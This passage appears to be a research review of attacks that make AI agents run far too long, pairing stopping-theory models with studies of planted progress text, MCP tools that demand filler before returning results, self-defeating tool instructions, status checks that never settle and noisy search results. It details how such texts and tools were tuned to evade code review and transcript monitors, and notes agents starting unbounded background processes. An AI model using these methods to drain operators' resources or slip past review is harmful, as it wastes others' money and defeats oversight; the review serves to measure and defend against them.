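Under the 1-in-50 source, about 36% of runs go past the 50th lookup. By then the agent has spent $50, and even if the next lookup reveals the truth, it will finish with $49, less than it would have earned by deciding at the start. It still has no reason to stop, because it can't recover the $50, and the next lookup costs $1 for a 1-in-50 chance of gaining $50.

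The agent correctly ignores what it has already spent, and the attacker relies on that. This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue because of what they have already spent. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the attack to a video platform that shows one advertisement after another. After each one, the viewer gets either what they came for or another advertisement. Watching one more is reasonable at that point, even for a viewer who would have been better off never opening the page.

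The fixed-date source depends on a promise that the attacker would rather break when the 50th lookup arrives, and an agent that foresaw this would not have waited. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the attacker can avoid this problem by releasing information gradually. In the invoice example, the agent would be 51% sure of one answer after the first lookup, 52% sure after the second, and so on until it was certain after the 50th. Most lookups add a point to its confidence in the answer that is ahead, and occasionally one changes which answer is ahead.

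After 20 lookups, for instance, the agent is 70% sure, and full information is worth $30 to it, exactly the cost of the remaining 30 lookups. If the attacker slowed down, the agent would stop and act on what it had already learned, which the attacker can't take back. The attacker therefore keeps to the schedule out of self-interest. Anyone who read the transcript would see an inquiry making slow but real progress.

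Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024), in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, call this suspense, and its inconclusive messages "plot twists". They extend the theory to sources with almost any preferences about the action, the truth and the timing, and find that whether a source uses suspense depends on its attitude to risk in the timing. A source that prefers a predictable delay creates a period of suspense during which the agent never stops. One that prefers to gamble on long delays uses no suspense and only tells the agent at each moment whether to continue.

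### Moved goalposts and persuasion to wait

A source can also exploit an agent's uncertainty about how much work remains. *Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) studies a principal who knows how long a task will take and an agent who does not. The principal first makes the agent optimistic that the task is easy. If the task is hard, the agent learns this only when it is close enough to the end to keep going, so it finishes a task it would not have started had it known.

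Suppose a full check of a supplier is worth $50 and takes either 30 or 70 steps, with equal probability, at $1 a step. An agent would refuse a check it knew would take 70 steps, but if it doesn't know the length, it expects 50 steps on average and is just willing to begin. If the attacker admits after 20 steps that the check takes 70, the remaining 50 steps are just worthwhile, so the agent finishes and pays $70 in total for a check worth $50. If long checks were more common, the attacker would have to admit to some of them at the start, so that an agent told nothing would consider a short check likely enough to begin.

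How long a source of information can delay an agent depends on who can tell when the work is done. *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (Liu, 2021) points out that in Ely and Szydlowski's model, the principal withholds information to keep the agent working even after she knows the task is complete. In Liu's own model, both sides can see when the task is complete, so the principal can only influence whether the agent gives up before then. An agent that can verify completion for itself therefore can't be kept working on a finished task, though it may still be drawn into one that isn't worth finishing.

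In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) consider a decision maker who also receives news that the source doesn't control. One of their examples is a drug regulator deciding when to order a recall. Patients keep sending reports, while the manufacturer chooses which further trials to run and wants to delay any recall. If the manufacturer can commit itself, its best strategy is to promise full disclosure after a delay, and the regulator waits for the disclosure.

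Without commitment, the regulator believes that promise only if the two sides want nearly the same thing. A manufacturer that badly wants to avoid a recall would have no reason to run a revealing trial when the date came. Instead it "pipets" information, in the paper's term. It reveals nothing while the regulator is content to wait. When she is about to act, it runs a test that either confirms a recall is warranted or lowers her suspicion just enough for her to hold off. The tests delay the recall in some cases, but on average the regulator gains nothing from them. She benefits only when the manufacturer's bias is small.

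Commitment matters more here than in *Attention Capture*, where the source controls everything the agent learns. Orlov and colleagues suggest that drug companies hand trials to outside research firms because those firms can commit them to testing later. A source that wants a quick decision is in a weaker position, because a decision maker who expects more information soon will wait for it. The source therefore ends up disclosing everything immediately.

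Pipetting also requires the source to know when the decision maker is about to act. A reactive attacker might infer this from an agent's queries.

### Endless waiting needs a false belief

In all of these models the wait is finite on average, because the agent understands its source. An attacker who wants the agent to wait indefinitely has to give it a false belief about what the source will do.

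An agent can rationally keep looking even if it thinks each lookup is unlikely to give an answer. At even odds, a lookup that might reveal the truth is worth its $1 if the chance of an answer is at least 1 in 50. If no answer ever comes, an agent that always puts the chance at 3% will never stop, and neither will one that always expects the next lookup to succeed. Each decision to continue is correct given the agent's belief, but the agent is wrong never to revise that belief. A tool that keeps reporting a job as "pending" can keep the agent expecting an answer.

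An agent that learns from its failures does eventually stop. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior, which treats every probability that the source answers as equally plausible. After n lookups without an answer, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2) by Bayes' rule. That is 1 in 2 at the start, 1 in 12 after ten failures and 1 in 50 after 48. At that point the next lookup is worth exactly what it costs, and every later one would be worth less. The agent therefore stops after about 48 lookups, so an attacker who never answers costs it $48.

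How long the agent persists depends heavily on its prior. If the source has answered nine of the agent's last ten queries, and the agent assumes that the new question is no harder, it will tolerate 488 failures before the expected chance of an answer drops to 1 in 50. An attacker can therefore make the agent wait longer by being helpful first. The agent can limit this by treating each question as a fresh case, or by giving more weight to recent failures than to old successes.

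A misplaced reward can have the same effect as a false belief. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider decision makers who enjoy suspense and so value information for its own sake. An agent might similarly gain b from each lookup regardless of what it learns, perhaps because its training rewarded signs of thoroughness. The net cost of a lookup is then c − b, and the bound becomes φ/(c − b). With a reward of 80 cents per lookup, the invoice agent may wait an average of 250 lookups instead of 50. With a reward of $1, there is no bound, even if the agent's beliefs are accurate.

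### When the agent doubts its own probabilities

The updating agent starts with a single prior. An agent that doesn't trust any single prior may instead consider a range of them and choose the option that does best in the worst case. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and it can either prolong a search or prevent one.

Epstein and Ji (2017), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, study how long a source of information can delay a rational agent, using two urns of red and blue balls. The agent knows that half the balls in the first urn are red. The second urn has more balls of one colour, by a known amount, but the agent doesn't know which colour. The agent may bet on a ball from either urn, and before betting it may pay to watch a noisy signal of the second urn's majority colour. The agent considers a range of probabilities that this colour is red, and the width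 of that range is the ambiguity.

As the range of probabilities it considers widens, the agent plans to watch the signal for longer, until at a certain width it bets on the known urn without watching. In the paper's numerical example, an agent that considers probabilities from 48% to 52% pays for the signal, while one that considers 47.5% to 52.5% refuses it. Watching time rises only slightly before that cutoff. For a signal that favours neither colour, the paper's formulas give an average of 0.607 units with no ambiguity and 0.609 with the range of 48% to 52%.

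The cutoff exists because the agent assumes the worst case, in which the signal is least likely to reveal anything. In that case, a short look would not change the bet, and a look long enough to change it would not be worth the delay. Epstein and Ji find a similar effect in Wald's problem of choosing between two hypotheses. The cautious agent stops if stopping with the same answer is optimal under every prior in the range. But it may also stop when continuing would be optimal under each of those priors taken alone.

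Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, reach a different result for an agent that looks for conclusive proof of one possibility. Suppose the invoice agent is looking for proof of fraud. Such proof exists only if the invoice is false, in which case each lookup has a 10% chance of finding it. An agent with a single prior of 50% lowers its estimate of the chance of fraud after every failed lookup. After 21 failures the estimate is below 10%. At that level another lookup is no longer worth $1, so the agent pays the invoice.

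Now suppose the agent considers every prior probability of fraud from 30% to 70%. Early on, its worst case is that fraud is unlikely and the search will be wasted. As it gets closer to paying, its worst case becomes that the invoice is false and the search has merely been unlucky. It therefore continues until the probability of fraud has fallen to 10% even from a prior of 70%, which takes 29 failures. Auster and colleagues give the example of a theorist who keeps working on a theorem that is probably false.

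A sophisticated agent foresees that it will search for too long, and may stop early to prevent this. Auster and colleagues show that it stops at random, around the point where its worst case is about to switch. For the invoice, their formulas imply that the agent has about a 2% chance of giving up and paying at each lookup from roughly the third to the ninth. About one in seven unsuccessful searches would end this way, and the rest would run to 29 lookups.

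The two papers differ mainly in how they treat the agent's later changes of mind. Epstein and Ji choose the set of probabilities so that a plan that is best at the start stays best. Auster and colleagues let the agent reconsider its worst case at every step, which is closer to how a model reassesses what could still go wrong after each tool call. If their agent could commit to a plan at the start, its best plan for the invoice would be to stop after about 20 failures.

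## False signs that a task is unfinished

The attackers described so far tamper with evidence about a question, such as whether an invoice is genuine. An attacker can instead mislead the agent about its own progress. An agent that has established that the invoice is genuine still won't pay it while it believes its checks are incomplete.

To stop at the right point, an agent needs to know how much of the task it has completed, what the next step would add, and what counts as finished. An attacker can falsify any of these. A planted note might describe the invoice check as half complete when no work remains. A supplier's portal might show the bank record as available only after one more stage, although it could release the record immediately. Or the agent's instructions might define the check as finished only when the supplier's directory stops changing, which never happens.

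Most agents have little protection against such errors. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 end a normal run on a signal the model generates. Models also misjudge completion when nobody is attacking them. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested embodied agents, which move through an environment and must report when they have reached their goal. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept issuing navigation commands. Gemini-3.1-Pro made the same error only four times.

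### Planted text about progress

Xu and colleagues measured how far planted text can prolong an agent's run. Their attacker writes a passage into a source that the agent will read. The attacker knows the type of task but can't see the agent's instructions or follow its progress, so the passage can't react to the agent's actions. It can still affect every later judgement of whether the task is finished, because it stays in the agent's context.

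The study used 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps of web browsing, file handling or calculation to answer. Xu and colleagues wrote ten templates for the planted text, grouped into four families, and filled them in for each task. They ran every combination of task and template five times on each of eight models, for 3,000 runs per model. They measured step amplification, the number of steps under attack divided by the number without an attack.

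| Family | What the planted text does | Average step amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Sets a coverage target that the agent can't reach | 2.51 |
| | Adds one sub-goal after another | 2.11 |
| | Describes the task as almost complete | 2.42 |
| Human biases | Imitates a system order to verify more | 2.56 |
| | Appeals to the effort already spent | 2.55 |
| | Cites what experts supposedly do | 2.23 |
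| Task structure | Demands a check of every check | 2.12 |
| | Makes each part of the answer depend on another, in a circle | 1.99 |
| Reward | Praises the agent and encourages it to continue | 2.71 |
| | Awards a made-up score that is too low | 2.24 |

Across all models and templates, attacked runs took 2.33 times as many steps as normal runs. Most templates overstate the remaining work, but the most effective one mainly offers praise. This fits the earlier case of an agent that gains something from each lookup regardless of what it learns. Appeals to past effort also worked well, as they do on people who commit the sunk-cost fallacy.

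Injected noise prolonged tasks less when their answers could be checked. The imitation system order multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics. Praise multiplied it by 3.71 on history and 1.68 on science. Each category contains only eight to ten tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. An agent that has computed a number can compute it again, and if the two results agree, it has evidence that the work is finished. A history question has no such end point, because there is always another source to consult.

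A checkable answer helps only if something checks it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) studied agents that kept revising their work without an attacker. When the measure of success was hidden, a separate judge model mistook unproductive changes for progress at a rate of 0.44. When the judge was given the full specification, it rejected edits that only polished the wording, and its error rate fell to zero. The agent's error rate in assessing its own work fell only from 0.56 to 0.50, because it accepted its own claims without comparing them with the specification.

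### How the models differed, and what adaptation added

Xu and colleagues then built LoopTrap, a program that adapts the planted text to the model and the task. It first tests the target agent on four trivial questions, each with and without a planted instruction, to identify which kinds of pressure work on it. GPT-4o, for example, needed two steps to name the largest ocean, but eight with a planted instruction to verify its verification.

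For each task, LoopTrap picks a promising strategy, writes three candidate texts and plants the one it rates highest. If the run doesn't at least double in length, LoopTrap examines the agent's steps, works out why the text failed and tries again. It tries up to three times in each of 20 rounds, and turns successful texts into templates. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks on which LoopTrap at least doubled the length of the run.

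| Model | Amplification, fixed texts | Amplification, adapted texts | Tasks at least doubled by adapted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50 | 3.87 | 98.3% |
| Grok-4 | 3.36 | 4.07 | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 3.73 | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 4.22 | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 2.49 | 81.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.74 | 4.31 | 88.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.73 | 3.34 | 86.7% |
| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 2.61 | 71.8% |
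| Average | 2.33 | 3.57 | 86.3% |

With fixed texts, GPT-4o-mini was on average the easiest model to delay and GLM-5 the hardest. (The paper's prose names GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Pro instead, but its table of results doesn't support that.) The effect also varied widely by strategy. Kimi-K2-Thinking took 2.80 times as many steps as normal when it read an imitation system order, but slightly fewer than normal when the text told it to check every check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less affected by imitation orders, which led it to take 1.63 times as many steps, than by appeals to past effort, which led it to take 2.74 times as many.

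Adapted texts exploit these differences. Gemini-3-Pro had looked fairly safe against fixed texts but had the highest amplification against adapted ones, so a model that ignores generic text may still be vulnerable to a passage written for its weaknesses. Some of the gain also comes from fitting the wording to the task. In one task, GPT-4o had to find which two capitals in a group of Asian countries are furthest apart, which normally took six steps. A generic text about coverage added one step. LoopTrap's text mentioned the capitals and divided the question into phases, and the agent then spent 17 steps going from site to site looking for a table of distances. After 24 steps in total, it had calculated the distances from coordinates and given the same answer as in the normal run.

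Xu and colleagues also report a peak amplification of 25, but don't identify the model or task that produced it. The averages are a better guide to what an attacker could expect, though even those depend on a lot of practice. LoopTrap can make up to 60 attempts on a task and reads the agent's steps after each failure. An outsider who plants text on a website usually couldn't do that, and would have to practise on a similar agent. This might not take long, since LoopTrap had succeeded on 79% of the combinations of model and task after five rounds.

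The simulated tools in these experiments returned plausible text generated from the task. This removes unrelated causes of delay, such as pages that fail to load, but doesn't show how the same text would work amid the clutter of real search results. The models are also old. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the ten strategies on the newer Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Sonnet 5, delivering the text through a tool instead of a web page. On two tasks with checkable results, merging text files and creating a chat channel, the agents made between two and ten times as many calls as normal. The highest figure came from runs that used all 40 allowed calls. Newer models are therefore still vulnerable, and a checkable task doesn't protect an agent that keeps following requests in the tool's output instead of checking the result.

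### Tools that withhold a result

An agent can dismiss a planted comment about its progress and still finish the task, but it has less choice when a tool it needs withholds the result. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents find and use outside services. The attacker runs one of these services. The agent chooses the tool for a legitimate reason, and the tool eventually returns the correct result.

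Before returning its result, the tool reports progress through a series of supposed stages, and each reply instructs the agent to call again for the next one. Each call must include a long sequence of filler, written out in full. If the model abbreviates the sequence, the tool requests a corrected version and doesn't advance to the next stage. After the last stage, the tool returns the result, which it could have returned at the start.

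Zhou and colleagues refined the wording with an automated search that made one small change at a time and favoured the versions that most reliably produced long runs. They tested six models on 464 questions from two tool-use benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. The table gives the BFCL results. Its last column counts only runs in which the attack worked and the agent completed the user's task.

| Model | Tokens written normally | Tokens under attack | Increase | Tasks completed normally | Attack worked and task completed |
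|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 times | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 times | 100% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 times | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 times | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 times | 98.5% | 82.7% |

The 658-fold increase is due in large part to Mistral Large's very short normal answers. Under attack, it wrote fewer tokens than any other model. Totals under attack ranged from about 57,000 to 90,000 tokens, so an operator can predict fairly well how many extra tokens each question will use, whatever the ratio. On ToolBench, the smallest increase was still about 65-fold.

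An attack that only lengthens a single reply, such as a decoy reasoning problem, can't exceed the model's limit for one reply, which was 16,384 tokens here. Zhou and colleagues got past that limit by spreading the output over several calls. Their comparison attack, matched to the same budget, used six calls. Steps therefore rose far less than tokens, so measuring the harm by step amplification would greatly understate it.

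The long runs also slow down other users of the same hardware. They took up between 35% and 74% of the memory the server uses to keep track of ongoing conversations, compared with under 1% normally, and a harmless workload running at the same time slowed to about half its usual speed. Electricity use rose by 100 to 560 times.

In stopping terms, the attacker falsifies the value of the next step. Another call does bring the agent closer to the result, but only because the tool requires that call before returning it, and the stages do nothing to produce the result. This closely resembles the fixed-date source in *Attention Capture*, except that the agents in these experiments didn't weigh the result against the tokens they used while waiting for it.

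Monitoring the conversation rarely detects the attack. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to watch for suspicious behaviour in their own output, and had two safety models judge the full transcript. Each method flagged the attack less than 3% of the time, although the same methods often flagged decoy reasoning problems. The final answer is correct and the long calls look like part of the tool's procedure, so a judge that looks for harmful or irrelevant content finds little to flag. Someone who knew how the tool normally behaves would notice the difference immediately.

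The experiments gave each agent a task that needed only one tool, and the tools returned placeholder data. An agent with a second source for the same information might give up on the first. *Clawdrain* (2026) adapted the attack to OpenClaw, an agent that can load third-party skills and often has access to a command line or a Python interpreter. It argues that when agents can combine such general-purpose tools, these attacks change in ways that simulations can't capture. For instance, an agent might produce the filler with a short program instead of writing every token itself, so the attack would cost the victim much less.

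### Instructions that make every attempt fail

A tool can also keep an agent busy without any promise of progress if its instructions guarantee that each attempt fails. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) examined agents that write a program to call all the tools they need instead of calling them one at a time. The program runs in an isolated environment. If it fails, the agent reads the error message, rewrites the program and runs it again.

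Felendler and colleagues gave such an agent access to a database whose connection tool had a false instruction in its description. The instruction required the agent to refresh the session immediately after connecting, supposedly to validate the connection. The refresh cancelled the connection, so the query that followed always failed. The agent then wrote a new program, followed the same instruction and failed again, so it never ran the user's query.

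The apparent value of the next step is false here too, but in a different way. The tool with invented stages does deliver its result if the agent persists, whereas another attempt at the database query can't succeed as long as the agent follows the instruction. An agent that learned from repeated failure would eventually stop, but one that treats each rewritten program as a fresh start has no reason to.

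The evidence for this attack is thinner than for the others. Felendler and colleagues found consistent results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but don't report how many attempts the agents made. The normal workflow they describe includes a limit on retries, and a system that enforced one would end the loop at that limit. They also found that the attack works on agents that call tools one at a time, though they consider it more serious when the agent rewrites its code automatically, because a person then can't intervene between attempts.

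Code can also run indefinitely without an attacker or an error. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that had access to email, Discord and a file system. In response to harmless requests, they readily started background processes with no condition for ending them, so short tasks ran without limit.

### True reports of a condition that never settles

Every attack described so far involves a false statement about the remaining work, the stages of a procedure or the purpose of a refresh. Yu and colleagues showed that an attacker can also prolong a run with a tool whose reports are all accurate.

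Their attacker is a customer of a company that sells business software with an AI agent. The customer pays a fixed subscription, while the company pays for each model call, so keeping the agent busy costs the company money. The customer writes the agent's request and can also submit a third-party tool, which the company reviews before making it available.

In the main example, the customer asks the agent to create a channel for a team, post a message in it, and confirm that the team's directory has finished synchronising before stopping. If nobody is changing the directory, the customer's tool reports on the first check that synchronisation is complete, and the agent finishes after five calls. If people keep changing it, the synchronisation may never catch up. The agent then creates the channel, posts the message and keeps checking. With Qwen3.8-27B, it continued in all three repetitions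 until it reached its limit of 200 iterations, with one call in each, although the channel and message were in place every time.

That limit is high. The three agent set-ups in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) had limits of 25 to 40 rounds, and the same attack would have caused far fewer calls under those limits.

Yu and colleagues varied the conditions to find out what kept the agent going. They used Qwen3.8-27B, the same channel task and a 40-turn limit. Each figure is the median of three runs.

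| What the agent faced | Calls | Status checks among them | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new updates | 5 | 1 | Agent finished |
| Ten updates, then no more | 37 | 33 | Agent finished |
| Continual updates | 40 | 36 | Reached the limit |
| Updates that stopped after 45 seconds | 40 | 36 | Reached the limit |
| Continual updates, but the target fixed at the first check | 22 | 18 | Agent finished |
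| No status tool | 7 | 0 | Agent finished |

The agent stopped whenever the status tool reported completion, so it wasn't just calling it out of habit. The tool also had no effect by itself, since the agent made four calls and never used it when given the original request without the condition about synchronisation. With an unrelated extra request, the agent made about 26 calls, searching its other tools for a payroll function that didn't exist, and never called the status tool. An impossible request can therefore waste effort without any special tool, though it wasted less in this test.

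In these simulations, the continual updates never ended because a new one arrived every three seconds and the synchronisation processed one every four. The backlog grew on average by about one update every 12 seconds, while the agent waited for it to reach zero. This is the same problem as waiting for evidence to reach a threshold when the evidence is drifting away from it, except that here every observation is correct and the agent's checks don't affect what it observes.

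### Results by model

Yu and colleagues tested four models on selected tasks from several benchmarks. The table shows the number of calls without and with the attack for the five business benchmarks. Fractional counts are medians of an even number of runs.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B | Nemotron-3-Super | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (the channel task) | 5 → 200 | 5 → 200 | 6 → 201 | 5 → 26 |
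| WorkBench | 2 → 120 | 2 → 16 | 2 → 120 | 2 → 17 |
| Enterprise-Worlds | 7.5 → 200 | 6 → 22 | 8 → 200 | 6 → 16 |
| STATE-Bench | 4 → 114 | 5 → 106 | 5 → 107 | 6 → 33 |
| Toolathlon-GYM | 30 → 44 | 29 → 40 | 40 → 65.5 | 28 → 48.5 |
| Average amplification (geometric mean) | 19.3 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 4.1 |

In 11 of these 20 results, the agent reached its limit, so the amplification partly reflects where Yu and colleagues set that limit. The ratios for Toolathlon-GYM are low because its task already takes about 30 calls or more without an attack, which leaves little room for growth under a limit of 40 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up on its own much more often than Qwen or DeepSeek.

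Sonnet 5 nevertheless produced the largest amplification in the study, 93.88. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps by writing code, its requests to the apps rose from 29 to about 2,720. The agent was limited to 60 interactions, so it must have averaged at least 45 requests per interaction. It had presumably written code that checked the status in a loop. A limit on the agent's turns does not control such a loop.

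The largest figures are best cases for the attacker. For several benchmarks, Yu and colleagues compared the longest attacked run with the median normal run, and many entries come from only one to three runs. They also chose the tasks and searched for an effective tool and request for each model. Their comparison with earlier attacks is more consistent, with three repetitions and a 40-turn limit throughout. In that comparison, the attack multiplied the number of calls by 7 to 10 on both Qwen and Sonnet 5. Sonnet's advantage in the table may therefore depend partly on which tool and request it faced.

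The attack may raise costs by less than it raises the number of calls. In the same comparison, it increased the tokens processed by a factor of 8.7. But an agent resends almost the same conversation with every call, and providers can store and reuse the part that hasn't changed. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the actual bill, but when they counted the repeated text only once, the factor fell to 1.6.

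### Why checking for truth isn't enough

The attacks differ in what they falsify, and so in what a defender would have to check.

| Attack | What is false | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text (LoopTrap) | Progress: the text overstates the work that remains | Comparing the claim with the work already done |
| Withheld result (*Beyond Max Tokens*) | Value of the next step: the invented stages contribute nothing | Comparing the tool with its normal behaviour |
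| Circular instructions (Felendler and colleagues) | Value of the next step: another attempt can't succeed | Testing what the required refresh does |
| Unsettled condition (OverServe) | Definition of done: the agent waits for something the work doesn't need | Asking whether the condition belongs to the task and can be met |

A reviewer who checks whether the OverServe tool's output is accurate will approve the tool, because its output is accurate. Yu and colleagues required each tool to pass a code review and a test run. The test used a system with no pending updates, where the tool correctly reported completion within two calls. The problem would have appeared only on a busy system, and even there the tool's answers would have been accurate. Five scanners and automated reviews flagged none of 22 tools produced by the method. One research detector flagged three, and another flagged one. These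 inspections examined the tools without the requests they need to have their effect.

The request is easier to catch, but not reliably. An automated reviewer scored requests on a scale where 1 means an ordinary business request and 0.7 is the minimum to pass. One version scored 0.6, below the minimum, while a paraphrase scored 0.7 and passed, even though both caused the same 40 calls.

This attack fits the earlier finding that endless waiting requires a false belief, although nobody told the agent anything false. The agent behaves as if the synchronisation will finish soon, even after dozens of reports that it hasn't. In the simulation, each report gave the number of pending updates, so an agent that compared them would have seen the number rising. That isn't conclusive, because the backlog also rose at first in the runs with only ten updates, where waiting eventually worked. But a backlog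 that keeps growing is a good reason to expect the next check to fail too.

An agent could also ask what it would do differently after the next report. Once the channel exists and the message is posted, no report about the directory would change either, so the value of information is zero for the original task. Checking matters only because the request also required confirmation. An agent that accepts this definition of done is right to keep checking, as long as it thinks the condition will be met soon enough.

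*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes separating the agent's claim that it has finished from the authority to stop. The agent submits a certificate of completion, and a fixed program checks it against a trusted description of the task and a tamper-proof record of tool results. This would help against planted text, because a web page can't change the trusted description. But it wouldn't help if a malicious customer wrote that description, because the program would find the synchronisation incomplete and correctly refuse to let the agent stop.

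An attacker who supplies a tool can also change when an agent treats its task as finished, though less reliably than a customer can. In a further test on customer-support tasks, Yu and colleagues left the request unchanged and relied only on the tool's name and description. The agents used the tool in 16 of 29 runs, and the median number of calls rose by 1.6 to 3.6 times across four models. A trusted description of the task would help in this case, because the user never asked for the extra condition.

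If the customer does ask for it, the company has to decide which conditions its agent may wait for. One control run suggests a workable rule, which is to wait only for the updates that existed at the first query. When the tool checked only for those, the agent finished after 22 calls, even though newer changes were still arriving. The customer still got confirmation that the directory was up to date as of a definite moment.

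## Noisy search results and decoy problems

Agents also run long when their search results are poor or when a page they read contains a hard, unrelated problem, even if an attacker never tells them that their task is unfinished.

### Searching past the point of usefulness

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and Duke University, measures how much language models search when nobody is attacking them. Its benchmark has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others assume something false, such as that tigers lay eggs, or omit something essential, such as which Georgia the user means when asking for its capital. The correct response is to abstain, by saying that the question has no known answer or by pointing out what is missing.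 Searching cannot answer these questions, so they test whether a model stops searching when it should.

Xie and colleagues measure efficiency in tokens per correct response. They add up the cost of every question and divide by the number of correct responses, counting a proper abstention as correct. The cost of one question is

tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches,

with weights based on typical prices. If a model searches more without getting more questions right, the measure rises.

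Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but cut correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. It also doubled the tokens used per correct response, from 382 to 765. Much of the drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight lost 2.5 points on average.

Most of the benefit came from the first few searches. When OpenAI's o4-mini could search up to three times, its accuracy across both kinds of question was 60.9%, compared with 57.4% without search. Allowing up to 19 searches lowered accuracy to 60.1% and nearly doubled the cost of a correct response.

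To count unnecessary searches, Xie and colleagues took runs that had ended correctly, removed the last searches one at a time, and checked whether the model would still have been right. The models had made 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, which is 70% too many but only about one extra search for every four questions. Systems built for long investigations use many more tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research used 38,900 per correct response, more than 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search.

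### What prolongs a search

Poor search results greatly increased token use but barely affected the answers. When Xie and colleagues replaced an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia with a noisy collection of other web pages, the number of tokens used per correct response rose by a factor of 3.6, from 733 to 2,607. Accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, and abstention hardly changed, so an operator who checked only the answers would barely notice. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase in tokens to extra searches, but the token count also includes the text that each search returns, so longer pages could account for part of the increase.

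Evidence that a question has no answer helps a model stop. Models correctly abstained on 89% to 99% of unanswerable questions when everything they retrieved suggested there was no answer, but on only 16% to 20% when everything seemed to support some answer. Documents suggesting there was no answer made up just 13% to 22% of the results for these questions, because people mostly write about what they know. Adding ten artificial documents of this kind per question raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search engine ranked them too low. Changing the models' instructions worked better. Telling them they could abstain, showing them examples, or making them first assess whether the question was answerable raised abstention by an average of 11.5 points.

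Earlier turns of a conversation also affect whether a model abstains. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of up to nine turns that ended in the same question. The model was less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones. When the earlier questions were unanswerable, it abstained about as often as before, or slightly more. The cost rose with conversation length in every case.

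An attacker might exploit each of these effects. They could fill the search results with irrelevant pages, or plant pages that hint at an answer where none exists and lower the ranking of pages that would show there is none. They could also answer the agent's first few questions helpfully and then stop, as with the updating agent described earlier. These attacks are inferred, because Xie and colleagues tested ordinary noise, not pages chosen to cause delay.

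### How much of the evidence an attacker must control

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) controlled the noise directly by replacing the search engine with a program that wrote one new document for each query. The study set the probability that each document would look trustworthy, be relevant and be factually correct. It tested 12 systems on 400 questions, with a limit of 100 searches per question. The noise was random and did not react to the agent, so this too falls short of a real attack.

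The effect grew with the share of bad evidence. Average cost was about a fifth higher than with good documents when half the documents were degraded in one respect, and almost 90% higher when all of them were. An attacker would therefore probably need to control nearly everything the agent reads. That is hard on the open web, but much easier if the attacker runs the search tool or the agent is researching a supplier that few pages mention.

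Documents with correct facts can still prolong a search if they look unreliable. With good documents, GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort used up all 100 searches in 32.0% of runs. That rose to 62.7% when every document was factually correct but had the web address and style of a sensational junk site. At low effort, the same model was more likely to give up, with abstentions rising from 14.0% to 22.5%.

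Irrelevant documents also affected systems differently, causing liveness failures in some and confident mistakes in others. GPT models at high effort tended to search until they reached the limit, while those at low effort tended to abstain. Search-R1, a smaller model trained to search, gave wrong answers in 79.2% of runs, compared with 19.5% normally.

Planting a single conflicting page does little to delay an agent. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built artificial webs with thousands of articles and placed one plausible false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, but its average number of tool calls barely changed, from 6.45 to 6.61. Evidence to correct the error was available, and people using the same search tool still got 93% of the questions right. A consistent liar had the same effect in the invoice example.

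In one exception, GPT-5 made 162 calls while trying to put a series of regulatory events in order, and still failed. In another, OpenAI's o1 stopped after ten calls and reported that its data were incomplete, although several articles contained what it needed. Shah and Ozgur call this "epistemic paralysis" but describe it as an edge case.

Newer models often make the opposite mistake and stop too soon. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own web search, answered from the short extracts in the results without opening a page 53.6% of the time. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents on sites designed to steer them. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs on the hardest set, it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought an acceptable product instead of the best one. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) reports that agents tend to notice conflicting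 information early in a run, but often neither follow it up nor refer it to a person. An attacker who plants conflicting pages is therefore more likely to make such agents answer wrongly than to prolong their search.

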